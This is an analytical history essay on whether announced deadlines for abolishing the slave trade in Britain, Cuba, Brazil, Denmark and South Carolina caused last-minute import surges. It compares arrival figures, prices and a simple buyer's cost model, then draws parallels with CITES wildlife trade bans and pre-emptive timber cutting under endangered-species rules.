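The deadline applied to clearance, so merchants could still get a ship's papers early and lawfully sail months later, when it was ready. The *Kitty's Amelia*, which Black History Month's *Liverpool and the Slave Trade* calls the last British slaver, received its clearance at Liverpool on 27 April, four days before the deadline. It left in July under Captain Hugh Crow. Twenty Trees' *Abolition of the Slave Trade* gives its departure as 27 July and says it reached Jamaica with 233 captives on 25 January 1808, five weeks before landings became illegal.

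### Whether the freeze held

The best test for a surge would be a monthly count of slave ships clearing from Liverpool, London and Bristol from August 1806 to April 1807, compared with the same months in earlier years. The average of 38,000 captives a year for 1801 to 1807 is too broad, because it could hide a burst of sailings in those nine months and includes most of a year in which merchants could no longer send out new voyages.

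A fall in sailings would not by itself show that the freeze worked either, because the act of May 1806 had already closed the foreign markets, and a merchant with nowhere to sell might have kept his ship at home anyway. To separate the two effects, historians would need to know how many owners tried to bring new ships into the trade and failed. The obvious place to look would be the sworn statements that the Treasury's commissioners took in July 1806, if they survive.

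Some people in government were trying to buy enslaved men before the trade closed. Lieutenant Colonel Willoughby Gordon asked Liverpool's slave traders to help him get more of them for the West India regiments, according to LBHRG's *Pudsey Dawson*. Dawson, a former mayor of Liverpool who was not known as a slave trader, wrote to Gordon on 9 November 1806 and offered to help. The need to transport these recruits may explain reports of British slave ships sailing after 1 May 1807.

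## Cuba and Brazil: treaties that ended the trade after a delay

Once Britain had outlawed its own slave trade, it pressed other governments to do the same. Spain agreed in September 1817 to end its trade in May 1820. Brazil agreed in November 1826 to end its trade three years after ratification, which meant March 1830. In both cases, many people who bought and sold captives doubted that local officials would enforce the ban.

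Cuba's slave imports rose about sevenfold between 1814 and 1817, but the peak came in the year of the treaty, too early for the treaty to have caused it. Traders had been expecting a ban for several years, and a long war that had kept imports low had just ended.

### Cuban merchants take over the trade

Foreigners supplied Cuba with captives for most of its history, because Spain had no trading posts in West Africa. In 1789 the Spanish king opened the island to slave traders of almost every nation, and sugar planting spread quickly after the revolt in Saint-Domingue. *Foundation and Growth of the Cuban-Based Transatlantic Slave Trade, 1790-1820* (Felipe González, 2019) describes how the American and British bans forced Havana's merchants to learn the business themselves. Arrivals fell from 5,385 in 1807 to 1,674 in 1808. The next year the firm of Cuesta Manzanal bought an American frigate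 in London and sent it to Africa with three young Spaniards to learn how to trade there. The frigate reached Havana in June 1810 with 270 captives.

American slavers who had lost their legal market at home moved their operations to Cuba and sailed under the Spanish flag. By 1815 Cubans genuinely owned most of the ships. According to Force and Venegas Fornias (2025), in *Cuba as a Center of the Atlantic Slave Trade*, the island's slavers made large fortunes between 1808 and 1820 and reinvested them in plantations, which then needed more workers.

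### What Spain agreed to

In July 1814 Spain agreed with Britain that the slave trade was unjust and promised to consider how to act. Hansard's *Treaty between his Britannic Majesty and his Catholic Majesty*, signed on 23 September 1817, banned Spanish subjects from buying captives anywhere in Africa from 30 May 1820, though ships that had lawfully left port before then had five more months to finish their voyages. North of the equator the ban began as soon as the two governments exchanged ratifications, with six months for ships already on their way. Lord Castlereagh, who had warned in 1806 of a last-minute rush, was now Britain's foreign secretary and presented Parliament with the treaty, which gave merchants two years and eight months before the full ban.

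The treaty put no limit on how many ships could join the trade in the meantime. It required each ship to carry a royal passport and have a Spanish owner, a Spanish captain and a crew at least two-thirds Spanish, which kept out foreigners but not new Spanish investors. The passport allowed five captives for every two tons of the ship's size, compared with three in Havana's instructions to captains a few years earlier.

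Britain also promised to pay Spain £400,000 on 20 February 1818, to cover the Spanish ships that the British navy had already seized and the losses that abolition would cause. Spain would therefore receive the whole sum more than two years before the full ban, whatever happened to imports in between. Alexander von Humboldt, the Prussian naturalist who wrote a book on Cuba, thought posterity would "scarcely believe" that a king had accepted compensation for giving up such a trade. Felipe González finds that none of the money reached the Cuban merchants, so it gave them no reason to slow their imports.

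The treaty let warships of either navy search suspected slavers, but they could seize a ship only if it had captives on board, so a slaver still on its way to Africa could not be seized. Two courts with British and Spanish judges, one at Freetown in Sierra Leone and the other in Havana, would decide whether each seizure was lawful. In December 1817 the Spanish king added his own penalties of confiscation and ten years' imprisonment in the Philippines.

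### Yearly arrivals in Havana

In *El comercio y los buques negreros en el puerto de La Habana*, Alonso Sansón (2024) compares several sets of figures for the port, including those of SlaveVoyages and Humboldt's, which came from the customs house. He adds his own count from notaries' papers, port registers and newspapers. Felipe González's totals cover the whole island.

| Year | Humboldt (Havana) | SlaveVoyages (Havana) | Alonso Sansón (Havana) | Felipe González (all Cuba) |
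|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1814 | 4,321 | 4,908 | 3,859 | 4,814 |
| 1815 | 9,111 | 8,873 | 9,723 | 11,475 |
| 1816 | 17,737 | 20,967 | 18,871 | 23,046 |
| 1817 | 25,841 | 31,972 | 28,311 | 34,944 |
| 1818 | 19,902 | 20,394 | 21,149 | 25,949 |
| 1819 | 17,194 | 18,080 | 16,369 | 25,181 |
| 1820 | 4,122 | 20,100 | 17,716 | 28,608 |

All four series rise steeply to 1817 and fall in 1818, but Humboldt's last two figures differ from the rest. They suggest that the trade had almost stopped by 1820, whereas the other three series show a small increase that year. Humboldt's figures are probably wrong. Another old series gives his 1819 figure, 17,194, as the total for 1820, so somebody may have copied it into the wrong row, and his 1820 figure, 4,122, could cover only part of a year.

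By Alonso Sansón's count, 30 slave ships reached Havana in 1814 and 111 in 1817, and the average number of captives on each roughly doubled, from about 130 to 255. Merchants were using larger vessels. Frigates, the largest common type, increased from one to 13, and two-masted brigs from eight to 45. In Denmark and Charleston, by contrast, the rushes before the bans came mostly from extra ships.

### Expecting a ban before 1817

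Humboldt wrote that the slave trade "redoubled" once Britain and Spain had agreed to end it, but in his own figures, arrivals in Havana fell by almost a quarter in the year after the treaty. Felipe González's island-wide totals do show an increase, but of only 15 percent, from an average of 23,200 a year in 1815–1817 to about 26,600 in 1818–1820.

The treaty, signed in September 1817, also could not have caused that year's record imports. Alonso Sansón puts the time allowed for a round trip to Africa at four to twelve months, so a ship fitted out on news of the signing could not have returned before the year ended. The frigate *Herculina* left Spain in March 1817, loaded 558 captives at Zanzibar, and reached Havana in February 1818 with 290. Sixty-five people had drowned between decks during a storm on the way.

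Merchants may still have been hurrying, because they had many earlier warnings. A deputy in the Spanish parliament had proposed abolition in 1811, and Havana's planters had responded with a long protest and talk of joining the United States. Francisco de Arango y Parreño, the planters' most influential spokesman, wrote from Madrid in November 1815 that "the slave trade is about to fall". Merchants also faced a deadline unrelated to Britain, since a royal licence of 1804 let Spaniards import captives for only twelve years and was due to expire in April 1816. When no answer came from Madrid, Cuba's governor let the trade continue on his own authority, and the king did not formally renew the permission until February 1817.

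Anyone planning a voyage in 1815 or 1816 thus had good reason to think it might be among the last legal ones. Felipe González concludes that 1817 was the peak year because merchants, anticipating the ban, fitted out as many expeditions as they could. Alonso Sansón suggests more cautiously that rumours of the coming treaty would explain the peak. Neither cites a letter of the kind that survives from Charleston, in which a merchant says he sent a ship because of the ban, so the argument rests mainly on timing.

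In January 1818, after the treaty, the Spanish government issued a royal order telling merchants to use the time left to obtain captives and confirming that they would keep their exemptions from duty. In March 1817 it had let the port of Matanzas send slave ships directly to Africa, and that September it allowed foreign gunpowder for the African trade into Havana. The Danish government had also made the trade easier in the 1790s while promising to end it.

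### The effect of peace

The main rival explanation for the surge is the end of the Napoleonic Wars in 1815. Cuba's imports dropped whenever Spain was at war with Britain, because British traders could not enter Cuban ports and British warships seized Spanish vessels. The British navy kept capturing slave ships after the two countries became allies in 1808. Alonso Sansón counts fifty Spanish ships lost this way between 1810 and 1816. The low figure for 1814 is therefore a poor baseline for measuring a surge.

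When Britain and Spain stopped fighting in 1802, slave arrivals in Cuba rose sixfold in a single year, from 2,622 to 15,998, even though nobody in Havana was expecting a ban. The rise after the peace of 1814 was proportionally about as large but took three years.

After the earlier boom in 1802, arrivals fell back at once and averaged about 12,100 a year over the three years of peace. In the later boom, from 1815 to 1820, they averaged almost 24,900 a year, and they never returned to the old level while the trade was legal. Plantation growth and ten years of unmet demand must account for some of the difference. But the peace of 1802 also gave Cuba access to British suppliers, who had left the trade by 1815. Peace probably explains much of the recovery in 1815 and 1816, but it explains less well why arrivals then rose to twice the level of the earlier boom.

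The fall after 1817 is just as hard to interpret. The first rush may have met the most urgent demand, or peace may have released a backlog that was now clearing. The treaty itself could also have reduced imports, because it closed the coast north of the equator, where many Cuban merchants bought slaves. One of their main sources was the Rio Pongo, in what is now Guinea. Some kept going there despite the ban, and the authorities at Freetown condemned more than ten Spanish ships in 1819 and 1820.

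### Doubts about enforcement

Hansard's record of the House of Commons debate on the treaty in February 1818 includes a confident prediction that after May 1820 "there could be no slave trade carried on with the West Indies". But Felipe González writes that traders in Havana knew the colonial government would do almost nothing to enforce the law, and used the grace period to prepare for an illegal trade. They founded slaving companies in unprecedented numbers after 1815, and most of these firms were still trading after the ban.

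Planters' choice of captives is a further clue to whether they took the 1820 date seriously. Some Cubans argued for buying more women, so that births could replace imports. Madrid recommended this in January 1817, and the colonial government agreed that a third of each cargo should be female, but nobody enforced the rule. Buyers had long preferred men. In 1804, a Swedish ship with 136 captives had to leave Havana with 80 women unsold. If planters had expected the trade to end in 1820, they might have bought more women, as Jamaica's planters had. However, who arrived also depended on whom traders could get in Africa.

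Traders who doubted the ban still had reasons to hurry. Even a badly enforced law would expose ships to capture and add the cost of bribes, so a captive landed legally in 1819 was likely to be cheaper than one smuggled in later. The date apparently mattered to Cuban merchants, who asked the king for more time, partly on the grounds that they needed to import more women, and complained that Brazil's trade was still open. The king refused their request.

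The crews of two schooners, the *Catalina* and the *Bella Dolores*, signed their contracts in Havana on 20 May 1820 and sailed a week later, three days before the deadline for departures. Under the treaty they had until the end of October to return. On 22 July, when it was already illegal to set out, officials at the naval yard valued the brig *Amable Joaquina* for a voyage to Africa.

### After the deadline in Cuba

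Imports dropped by more than half once the legal trade ended. Felipe González's five-year totals, compiled with the historian David Eltis, cover both direct voyages from Africa and shipments from elsewhere in the Americas:

| Period | People landed in Cuba | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1811 to 1815 | 38,528 | 7,700 |
| 1816 to 1820 | 137,728 | 27,500 |
| 1821 to 1825 | 64,161 | 12,800 |
| 1826 to 1830 | 82,221 | 16,400 |

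These totals are well above older estimates. Humboldt estimated that 185,000 Africans reached Cuba, lawfully or not, between 1811 and 1825, while the first three rows add up to about 240,000.

The drop seems large only in comparison with the boom before it. Even in the first five years of the ban, ships landed more people each year than they had during the last years of the war. Imports were rising again by the late 1820s, and Barcia Zequeira (2022), in *Caracterizando la trata ilegal en Cuba*, estimates that more than 500,000 people were landed illegally between 1821 and 1866.

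The slump of the early 1820s could have had two causes. Smuggling was riskier than legal trading, which would have discouraged some merchants. Planters had also just bought an enormous number of people, and those who had bought more than they immediately needed could wait before buying again. The second effect would have faded as the captives died or planters cleared more land, which fits the recovery after 1825, although five-year totals are too coarse to show when the recovery began.

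### Brazil's three years' notice

Brazil declared its independence from Portugal in 1822 and wanted recognition from Britain, which made ending the slave trade one of its conditions. Brazilian ministers signed the treaty in Rio de Janeiro on 23 November 1826, and the two governments exchanged ratifications on 13 March 1827. Three years after that exchange, any Brazilian who carried on the African slave trade would be guilty of piracy. Merchants had nearly three years and four months from the signing, about seven months longer than Cuba's merchants had been given.

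Brazil was already the larger market in 1817, when Felipe González puts arrivals at 48,000 there and 35,000 in Cuba. After the treaty, arrivals in Brazil climbed to record levels in the last years of the 1820s, then fell steeply when the ban took effect. Brazil's peak came within the formal grace period, when merchants knew the date of the ban and had time for more than one voyage, so it is easier to connect with the treaty than Cuba's peak of 1817.

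Coffee makes it hard to tell how much of Brazil's surge the coming ban caused, as cotton does in South Carolina. Planters were clearing new land for coffee in the hills inland from Rio during the same years, and they would have wanted more workers with or without a ban. Brazil's landowners also had little reason to expect the ban to last, because their government had accepted it to win recognition abroad and depended on the support of the people who bought the captives.

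The quiet market after March 1830 is weak evidence that the ban was working, because buyers who had bought extra captives before the ban could wait, as in Cuba, and some still had to pay for people they had bought on credit. Brazil passed its own law against the trade in November 1831, but within a few years merchants were again landing captives in large numbers.

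## How far the deadlines caused the surges

Nearly every surge has a rival explanation, as coffee does in Brazil, so it helps to set the cases side by side.

The Danish totals lack a figure for the years just before the decree, but Marques (2013) gives a usable one in *The United States and the Transatlantic Slave Trade to the Americas, 1776-1867*. He estimates that Danish-flagged ships took 17,338 captives from Africa between 1782 and 1794, or about 1,330 a year. The numbers in the table are yearly averages unless a single year is given. The Danish and British numbers count people carried by ship, and the others count people landed.

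| Case | Notice | Who set the date | State aid or restraint | Before | During | After | Did buyers believe the ban? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish West Indies, 1792–1802 | Almost 11 years | The King, on ministers' advice | Loans, tax relief, trade opened to all | 1,330 | 2,500 | Small illegal trade, size unknown | Many planters doubted it |
| South Carolina, 1803–1807 | 4 years' expectation, 10 months' formal notice | Constitutional Convention, then Congress | Port reopened, no money | None legal since 1787 | 5,386 in 1804, 15,676 in 1807 | None legal | Merchants did |
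| Jamaica after the 1792 vote | About 4 years, never law | House of Commons | None passed | 9,400 | 14,400 | No ban in 1796 | Some did, until 1793 |
| Britain, 1806–1807 | 37 days to the last clearance | Parliament | Freeze on new ships | 40,000 | 38,000 | None legal | Probably |
| Cuba, 1817–1820 | 2 years 8 months | Spain and Britain, by treaty | Duty exemptions, royal encouragement | 23,200 | 26,600 | 12,800 | Traders expected little enforcement |
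| Brazil, 1826–1830 | 3 years 4 months | Brazil and Britain, by treaty | None known | 48,000 in 1817 | Record levels | Steep fall, then smuggling | Few landowners expected it to last |

Imports rose in Charleston, where merchants trusted the ban, and also in Cuba and the Danish islands, where many buyers did not. Government policy matches the outcomes better than trust in the ban does. The only grace period without a visible rise was the British one of 1806–1807, when Parliament had barred additional ships from the slave trade. But this is a single case, and the British average covers seven years, so it could hide a short rush.

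### What a buyer had to weigh

Mancall, Rosenbloom and Weiss (2000), in *South Carolina Slave Prices, 1722-1809*, assume that a planter would keep buying people as long as the income he expected from their work, after the cost of keeping them, was worth more than the price. High interest rates, expensive food and a high death rate would make him buy fewer. A coming ban also makes him choose between buying now and buying later.

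Suppose a planter wants one more field worker a year from now, just after a ban begins. Let P be the price today, C the cost of interest and upkeep for the year, and d the chance that the captive dies before the work starts. Let e be the chance that the ban is enforced, H the later price if it is, and L the later price if it is not. Buying early pays when:

(P + C) / (1 − d) < eH + (1 − e)L

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a planter can buy a captive for $300 now or wait a year until he needs the labour. If he buys now, interest at 8 percent adds $24 over the year and food and shelter add $20, for a total of $344. One captive in ten dies within the year, which the calculation counts only as a loss to the owner, so he spends about $382 for each one still alive when he needs the labour. If he waits, he expects to pay $460 if the ban is enforced and $300 if it is not. He puts the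 chance of enforcement at three in four, which gives an expected price of $420. Buying early therefore saves him about $38 for each surviving captive.

Changing one term at a time gives these results:

| Change to the example | Cost of buying now | Expected cost of waiting | Gain from buying now |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $382 | $420 | $38 |
| Enforcement is only an even chance | $382 | $380 | −$2 |
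| The ban would raise the price only to $400 | $382 | $375 | −$7 |
| One captive in five dies | $430 | $420 | −$10 |
| The ban is two years away | $479 | $420 | −$59 |
| The state lends the money free of interest | $356 | $420 | $64 |
| The captive earns $40 above upkeep during the year | $316 | $420 | $104 |

Buying long before a ban was less worthwhile, because each extra year added interest, upkeep and another chance that the enslaved person would die. An American planter in 1790 therefore had little reason to buy ahead of a ban in 1808, while a merchant in 1807 had plenty. Doubt about enforcement can also eliminate the gain from buying early, so Danish and Cuban buyers who expected a weak ban probably needed another reason to hurry, and the Danish loans provided one.

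The last row shows why the deadline's effect is hard to isolate. A planter who could put a captive to work at once and sell the crop at a good price profited from buying early, whether or not he expected the ban to take effect. The Charleston merchants who kept people in warehouses had no such income, so their behaviour is stronger evidence of anticipation than any planter's purchase.

### When the captives arrived

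Holding captives was expensive, so a surge caused by a deadline should be strongest near the end of the grace period. Charleston fits this pattern well, since arrivals rose every year and there was a final rush in the last three months of 1807. Jamaica's peak in 1793 came too early for a 1796 deadline, unless planters expected the Lords to choose an earlier date or feared that war would interrupt supply.

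Cuba's imports peaked in 1817, which also seems too early for the 1820 deadline to have caused the peak, but the yearly totals may hide a late rush. Felipe González counts 28,608 people landed in 1820, and the treaty allowed arrivals only until the end of October. If nearly all of them landed by then, the rate was about 2,900 a month, the same as in 1817. Smugglers may have brought some of them in November and December, which would make the legal rate lower. For Denmark, a ten-year average cannot show whether the trade sped up as 1803 approached.

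### Growth without a deadline

Cuba had already gone through one great surge before anyone there expected abolition. Marques counts 86,991 captives landed from 1791 to 1807, compared with 26,647 in the three centuries before. Spain had opened the trade to foreigners in 1789, and the revolt in Saint-Domingue then removed Cuba's main competitor in sugar and coffee. French refugees brought knowledge of both crops. Around Santiago de Cuba, the number of coffee plantations grew from eight in 1802 to 192 in 1807, and Frenchmen owned 160 of them.

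Cuba also faced a deadline in these years. The permission of 1789 was about to expire when the revolt began, and Havana's planters hurried to get it extended for six years. But the Crown kept renewing the permission, so its expiry was a much weaker threat than a ban, and imports stayed high long after the first renewal. The Danish government opened its monopoly trade in the same decade, and Danish planters sold into the same sugar market as Cuba's. An increase as large as the Danish one could therefore have happened without a ban.

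War had a large effect too. Marques's estimates of the captives taken from Africa under each flag show who gained from it:

| Flag | 1782–1794 | 1795–1807 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 356,400 | 10,972 | down 97 percent |
| British | 424,518 | 500,680 | up 18 percent |
| Portuguese | 351,174 | 442,933 | up 26 percent |
| Danish | 17,338 | 32,087 | up 85 percent |
| American | 34,565 | 130,829 | up 279 percent |
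| All flags, including Spanish and Dutch | 1,209,643 | 1,126,920 | down 7 percent |

Neutrality, as well as the decree, may explain why Danish shipping nearly doubled while the trade as a whole shrank slightly. American shipping grew much faster than Danish shipping. Both countries were neutral for most of the wars between Britain and France, so their ships could trade where those of the warring powers could not. The National Park Service's *Saint Croix's Golden Age of Sugar* notes that the island's good years coincided with wars between colonial powers.

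Charleston accounts for part of the American growth. American merchants landed nearly 45,000 captives in the Lower South from 1803 to 1807, which implies that about 50,000 embarked. Without those 50,000, the American total for the second period would still be about 80,000, more than twice that of the first. Most of those 80,000 went to foreign colonies, a trade that Congress had outlawed in 1794 with no grace period. If neutrality alone could double American shipping, it might account for the whole Danish rise. The comparison is imperfect because American merchants started from almost nothing in 1782, when their war with Britain had barely ended. Neutral shipping also explains better how captives could reach St. Croix than why planters there bought so many.

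### New land and better crops

The threat of a ban made planters hurry to buy only where they already wanted more workers, which was mostly where they had new land to plant. Some planters in the older British colonies had no wish to buy, though they had heard the same debates in Parliament. In 1801 a Barbadian attorney told an absentee owner that he would as soon advise throwing money into the sea as buying Africans. Another resident wrote three years later that abolition would not hurt Barbados but would stop the expansion of newer territories such as Demerara, on the South American coast. Philip Morgan, who reports both remarks, adds that planters on the older islands could even gain from a ban, because it would raise the value of the people they already held.

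According to Mancall and colleagues, about 29,000 enslaved people lived in South Carolina's backcountry in 1790. By 1810 about 86,000 did, close to 44 percent of the state's enslaved population. Cotton planters would have brought many of them there even without a deadline, whether from Africa, the coast or other states.

Captives were also becoming more profitable to own. In *Slave prices, the African slave trade, and productivity in the Caribbean, 1674–1807* (2005), Eltis, Lewis and Richardson used sugar prices and the prices paid for nearly 230,000 people on arrival to estimate how much each worker produced, and found that average productivity rose throughout the Caribbean. Planters could therefore pay more for a captive than earlier generations had, even when sugar sold for the same price.

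### Prices around the closure

If buyers expect a ban to hold, the price of captives should rise before the deadline and stay high after it. Mancall and colleagues used appraisals of dead owners' estates to estimate the average value of an enslaved man in South Carolina's coastal lowcountry. Their averages were $197 in the 1790s, $393 from 1800 to 1809, and $343 from 1810 to 1815. Values therefore fell by about an eighth after the 1808 ban rather than showing a lasting rise, although averages over so many years could hide a brief jump in 1808.

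The price had also been low in the 1790s, when the state kept its port closed. Mancall and colleagues attribute this to weak demand for rice. They find that, over the whole period, a 1 percent rise in the price of rice raised the price of an enslaved man by about 1.1 percent. Crop markets evidently mattered more to buyers than the law on imports. The doubling after 1800 also suggests that demand grew strongly while Charleston was taking in record numbers of enslaved people, although the average includes several years before the port reopened.

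One letter supports the view that merchants rushed to bring in captives before the ban. In December 1806 J. Catalogne, a planter in Cuba, told his partner John Sabins, a slave captain from Rhode Island, that captives were "much cheaper at Charleston than here". He wanted Sabins to have some bought there and sent to Cuba, where he planned to plant up to 50,000 coffee trees. The same merchants sold in both Charleston and Havana, so if planters' demand alone had been drawing ships to Charleston, captives should not have been cheaper there. The merchants seem to have brought in more people than Carolina planters would buy at the Cuban price. However, Spain was at war with Britain, and the danger of the voyage may have kept Havana's price high.

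Prices on St. Croix stayed flat just after the ban. Bendtsen finds that some owners there profited from speculation but no evidence of large professional dealers. Nobody on the island appears to have held captives off the market on the scale seen at Gadsden's Wharf.

The evidence that the deadline caused the surge is strongest for Charleston in 1806 and 1807, where the timing, the merchants' letters and the withheld captives all support this explanation. Brazil's surge also fits the timing of the deadline, but a coffee boom may have contributed to it. In the Danish islands, the decree certainly contributed to the surge because it brought the loans and the sugar permits, but the fear of losing supply may have added little to their effect. The evidence is weakest for Jamaica, where high sugar and coffee prices can explain most of the surge.

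### Imports brought forward and imports added

Some of the extra purchases in a grace period only bring imports forward, as when a planter buys someone in 1801 instead of 1805. Others add to the total, because the planter would never have bought that person without the announcement. Working out how many were added requires comparing the extra captives carried before a ban with the number the ban later kept out.

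We can make a rough estimate for Denmark by assuming that, without the decree, Danish ships would have gone on carrying 1,330 captives a year, the average for 1782 to 1794. We also assume that this would have lasted until December 1807, when British forces occupied the islands and stopped the trade regardless of Danish law.

| Years | Without the decree | With the decree |
|---|---|---|
| 1793 to 1802 | 13,300 | 25,000 |
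| 1803 to 1807 | 6,700 | None, ignoring illegal voyages |
| Total | 20,000 | 25,000 |

On this baseline, Danish ships carried 11,700 extra captives during the grace period. At most 6,700 of those were imports brought forward from the next five years. At least 5,000 were therefore additional, so the first European ban on the slave trade would have increased the number of people shipped under the Danish flag up to 1807.

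The result depends heavily on the baseline. If Danish ships would have carried more than about 1,670 people a year without the decree, only a quarter above the assumed rate, then the decree reduced the total. A rate that high is quite possible, because neutral shipping grew so much in these years. But the baseline may instead be too high, since it includes the first two years of the grace period. Gøbel's figure of 25,000 also leaves out Danish ships that sailed directly between the West Indies and Africa, while Marques's estimates include every ship under the flag.

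The decree looks better over a longer period. The ban was still in force when Denmark recovered the islands in 1815, but Gøbel notes that by then Britain was trying to stop every country's slave trade. None of these totals includes the people already on St. Croix, whose death rate rose as planters used the new arrivals to expand the cane fields.

The longer a ban holds, the more likely it is to keep out more people than the rush before it brought in. The American ban permanently ended large-scale imports while cotton planting was still spreading west, so it probably kept out many more people than Charleston's merchants had hurried in. In Cuba, smugglers were landing over 16,000 people a year by the late 1820s, so the ban there must have offset much less of the earlier surge.

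### Whether delay was the price of a ban

Supporters of delay could reply that nobody was offering an immediate ban, and that a late one was better than none. By Philip Morgan's figures, ships carried about 80,000 captives a year across the Atlantic from 1780 to 1810, just over half of them under the British, American or Danish flag. In each year that all three countries waited, ships under their flags carried another 40,000 people or more.

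Earlier bans would not have spared all the captives imported in the surges, because other buyers could have taken some of them. In *British Abolition and its Impact on Slave Prices*, Lovejoy and Richardson (1995) dispute the common view that slave prices on the African coast fell substantially and permanently after Britain left the trade. If they are right, demand from elsewhere must have replaced much of the British demand.

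The American Convention probably could not have reached agreement without some delay, because South Carolina and Georgia threatened to stay out of the Union. Northern delegates also comforted themselves that slavery was dying anyway. Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut said that in time it would "not be a speck in our Country". Cabot thinks the trade's defenders cynically exploited this belief. But the committee had already settled on 1800 when General Pinckney asked for eight more years. The 39,000 to 67,000 people landed in Charleston after the port reopened all arrived in those extra years.

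Congress might not have banned slave imports in 1800 even if it had had the power, but every state had closed its ports by then, and few South Carolina legislators wanted to reopen theirs. As Kenneth Morgan points out, Congress banned imports as soon as the Constitution allowed, in 1808. The first twelve years of delay may have been needed to form a Union that could pass a ban. The last eight seem to have gained only a larger majority at the Convention.

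In Britain, offering a delay did not secure a ban in 1792, because the Lords never accepted the Commons' date. The Lords would almost certainly have rejected an immediate ban too. But waiting gave political opinion time to turn against abolition. Philip Morgan writes that by 1796 the Terror in France and the war in Saint-Domingue had made abolition suspect. Once the government backed a ban in 1807, Parliament passed one with five weeks' notice.

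The defence is weaker for Denmark, which had no elected parliament to win over. Ministers repeatedly refused the planters' appeals to postpone the ban, so they could probably have imposed an earlier date. Schimmelmann did, however, need his colleagues' consent, and an early announcement had some value abroad. Gøbel credits the news from Copenhagen with helping to bring the slave trade back before the House of Commons on 2 April 1792, though the hundreds of British petitions surely mattered more.

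Spain had the strongest case for a delay, because its government was yielding to a foreign power and Havana's planters had already talked of joining the United States. Traders landed nearly 80,000 enslaved people in Cuba from 1818 to 1820, and the ban that followed worked poorly. But a government that had to grant a delay did not have to leave the trade unlimited until the deadline or encourage merchants to use the time. Dundas's plan of 1792 would have allowed the trade eight more years but barred new ships from it within days.

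## Announced limits on wildlife trade and fossil fuels

Historians of the slave trade have to use yearly arrivals, a few prices and the occasional letter to infer what buyers expected. Researchers who study modern limits have better records. Governments report the permits they issue for trade in protected species, and for one American climate bill, daily prices in a betting market show how likely people thought it was to pass.

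These records show a rush before some limits, but not all. Traders hurried to buy some reptiles before bans, and forest owners in North Carolina cut trees early to avoid habitat rules. But economic models suggest that investors would stop building coal power plants years before a carbon limit began. The response depends largely on whether what people acquire early keeps its value once the rule applies.

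### How a wildlife ban takes effect

The main treaty on wildlife trade is CITES, the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species, which came into force in 1975 and covers about 35,000 species. According to *Towards informed and multi-faceted wildlife trade interventions* (Challender, Harrop and MacMillan, 2015), about 97 percent of these species are on Appendix II and about 3 percent are on Appendix I. Appendix II allows trade if the exporting country issues a permit and declares that the trade will not threaten the species' survival. Appendix I is for species threatened with extinction and prohibits commercial trade between countries.

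A species moves from Appendix II to Appendix I only if a member government proposes it and at least two thirds of the members voting agree. The vote takes place at a conference held every two or three years. A country that loses the vote can opt out by entering a formal reservation.

A change to a CITES listing normally takes effect 90 days after the conference ends, according to the United States government's *Notice to the Wildlife Import/Export Community* (2007). In March 2013, members meeting in Bangkok voted to put the big-headed turtle and three other Asian species on Appendix I. The ban began on 12 June, as Reptiles Magazine's *New CITES Herp Listings Effective June 12, 2013* reported.

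Traders have much longer to prepare than the 90 days between the vote and the ban, because they can read the proposal before the conference. *Wildlife trade bans can increase trading* (2007) puts the whole delay, from proposal to ban, at 240 to 420 days, so roughly 150 to 330 days come before the vote. For most of the delay, traders have to guess whether the ban will pass, as Charleston's merchants did before Congress acted in 1807.

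### Trade in the months before a ban

Philippe Rivalan of the University Paris-Sud and his colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2007 that legal trade tends to rise during this delay between the proposal and the ban, as traders try to beat the deadline. Prices can then climb steeply after the ban, according to the Associated Press story *Ban on Selling Wildlife May Fuel Trade*, carried by ENN. In South Korea the price of rhino horn rose by 400 percent in the two years after its ban, so anyone who had stocked up beforehand would have made a large profit.

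Susan Mainka of the World Conservation Union objected that repeated proposals on elephants since 1989 had not produced similar jumps in illegal trade. Her objection is a fair reason not to assume that every proposal sets off a rush, but it does not contradict Rivalan's main finding, which concerned legal trade.

The harder problem is that rising trade may prompt a ban. Governments are more likely to propose a species for Appendix I when traders are already buying more of it, so sales would rise before the ban even if no trader had heard of the proposal. Researchers therefore need a baseline, as they do for slave imports.

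Recorded wildlife trade can also grow simply because more countries join CITES, whose members have to report the permits they issue. In the abstract of a University of Chicago seminar, Frank (2018) reported little evidence of increased trade before bans, and attributed the difference from earlier studies to their failure to account for countries joining over time. A historian of the slave trade would make the same mistake by counting newly discovered shipping records as new voyages.

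In a larger 2022 study, the economist Hugo Mialon and two colleagues examined bans on 41 mammal species and 20 reptile species from 1979 to 2018. They found large spikes in legal trade before the reptile bans but not before the mammal bans. If Frank's data also covered mostly mammals and other animals that are hard to trade quickly, an average across all species could hide a rush for reptiles.

Mialon's team also looked at how the animals fared after the bans, comparing them with species that never received one. Clark (2022), in *International trade bans on endangered species tend to help mammals*, summarises the results:

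| | Mammals | Reptiles |
|---|---|---|
| Species that received a ban | 41 | 20 |
| Legal trade before the ban | No large spike | Large spike |
| Probability of being rated endangered or worse after a ban | Down by up to 17 percent | Up by up to 42.6 percent |

The team offers several possible explanations. Turtles and tortoises are easier to catch than most mammals, and many of the mammals are far larger and harder to ship. Reptiles in the pet trade are also less likely to survive transport. Their lower survival explains the damage better than it explains the spike, since traders who expect more animals to die have less reason to stockpile them.

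The reptiles' decline does not prove that the rush harmed them. The team had no historical data on other conservation measures, and governments may have banned trade in reptiles that were already declining unusually fast. But a burst of collecting could plausibly do lasting harm to a species with few breeding adults left. Mialon therefore recommends banning trade earlier, when a species is only near threatened and its specimens are less valuable.

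Rivalan's team wanted officials to watch permits and quotas more closely during the delay before a ban takes effect. That would work somewhat like Britain's 1806 freeze on new slave ships. Appendix II already requires export permits, so governments can limit a rush without a new law if they are willing to refuse applications.

### Cutting trees before the woodpeckers come

The U.S. Endangered Species Act makes it illegal to kill an endangered animal or damage its habitat, even on private land. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pine trees, so an owner whose pines grow old enough to attract the birds may lose the right to cut them. The rule has no start date for any one forest, but an owner with woodpeckers nearby can anticipate the restriction.

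Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, studied how forest owners in North Carolina responded to the Act's protection of red-cockaded woodpeckers, which nest in old pines. An owner could keep the birds away by cutting his pines before they grew old. He would give up some of the trees' growth but avoid the risk of being unable to sell them at all.

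In a later paper, Lueck and Michael (2004) found that in the 1980s owners harvested younger trees where restrictions were more likely. They found little sign of this in data from the 1990s, so the incentive did not always lead to early harvesting. Zhang studied the same woodpecker in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* and found that owners close to known or suspected habitat were more likely to cut their timber, and to clear whole stands when they did.

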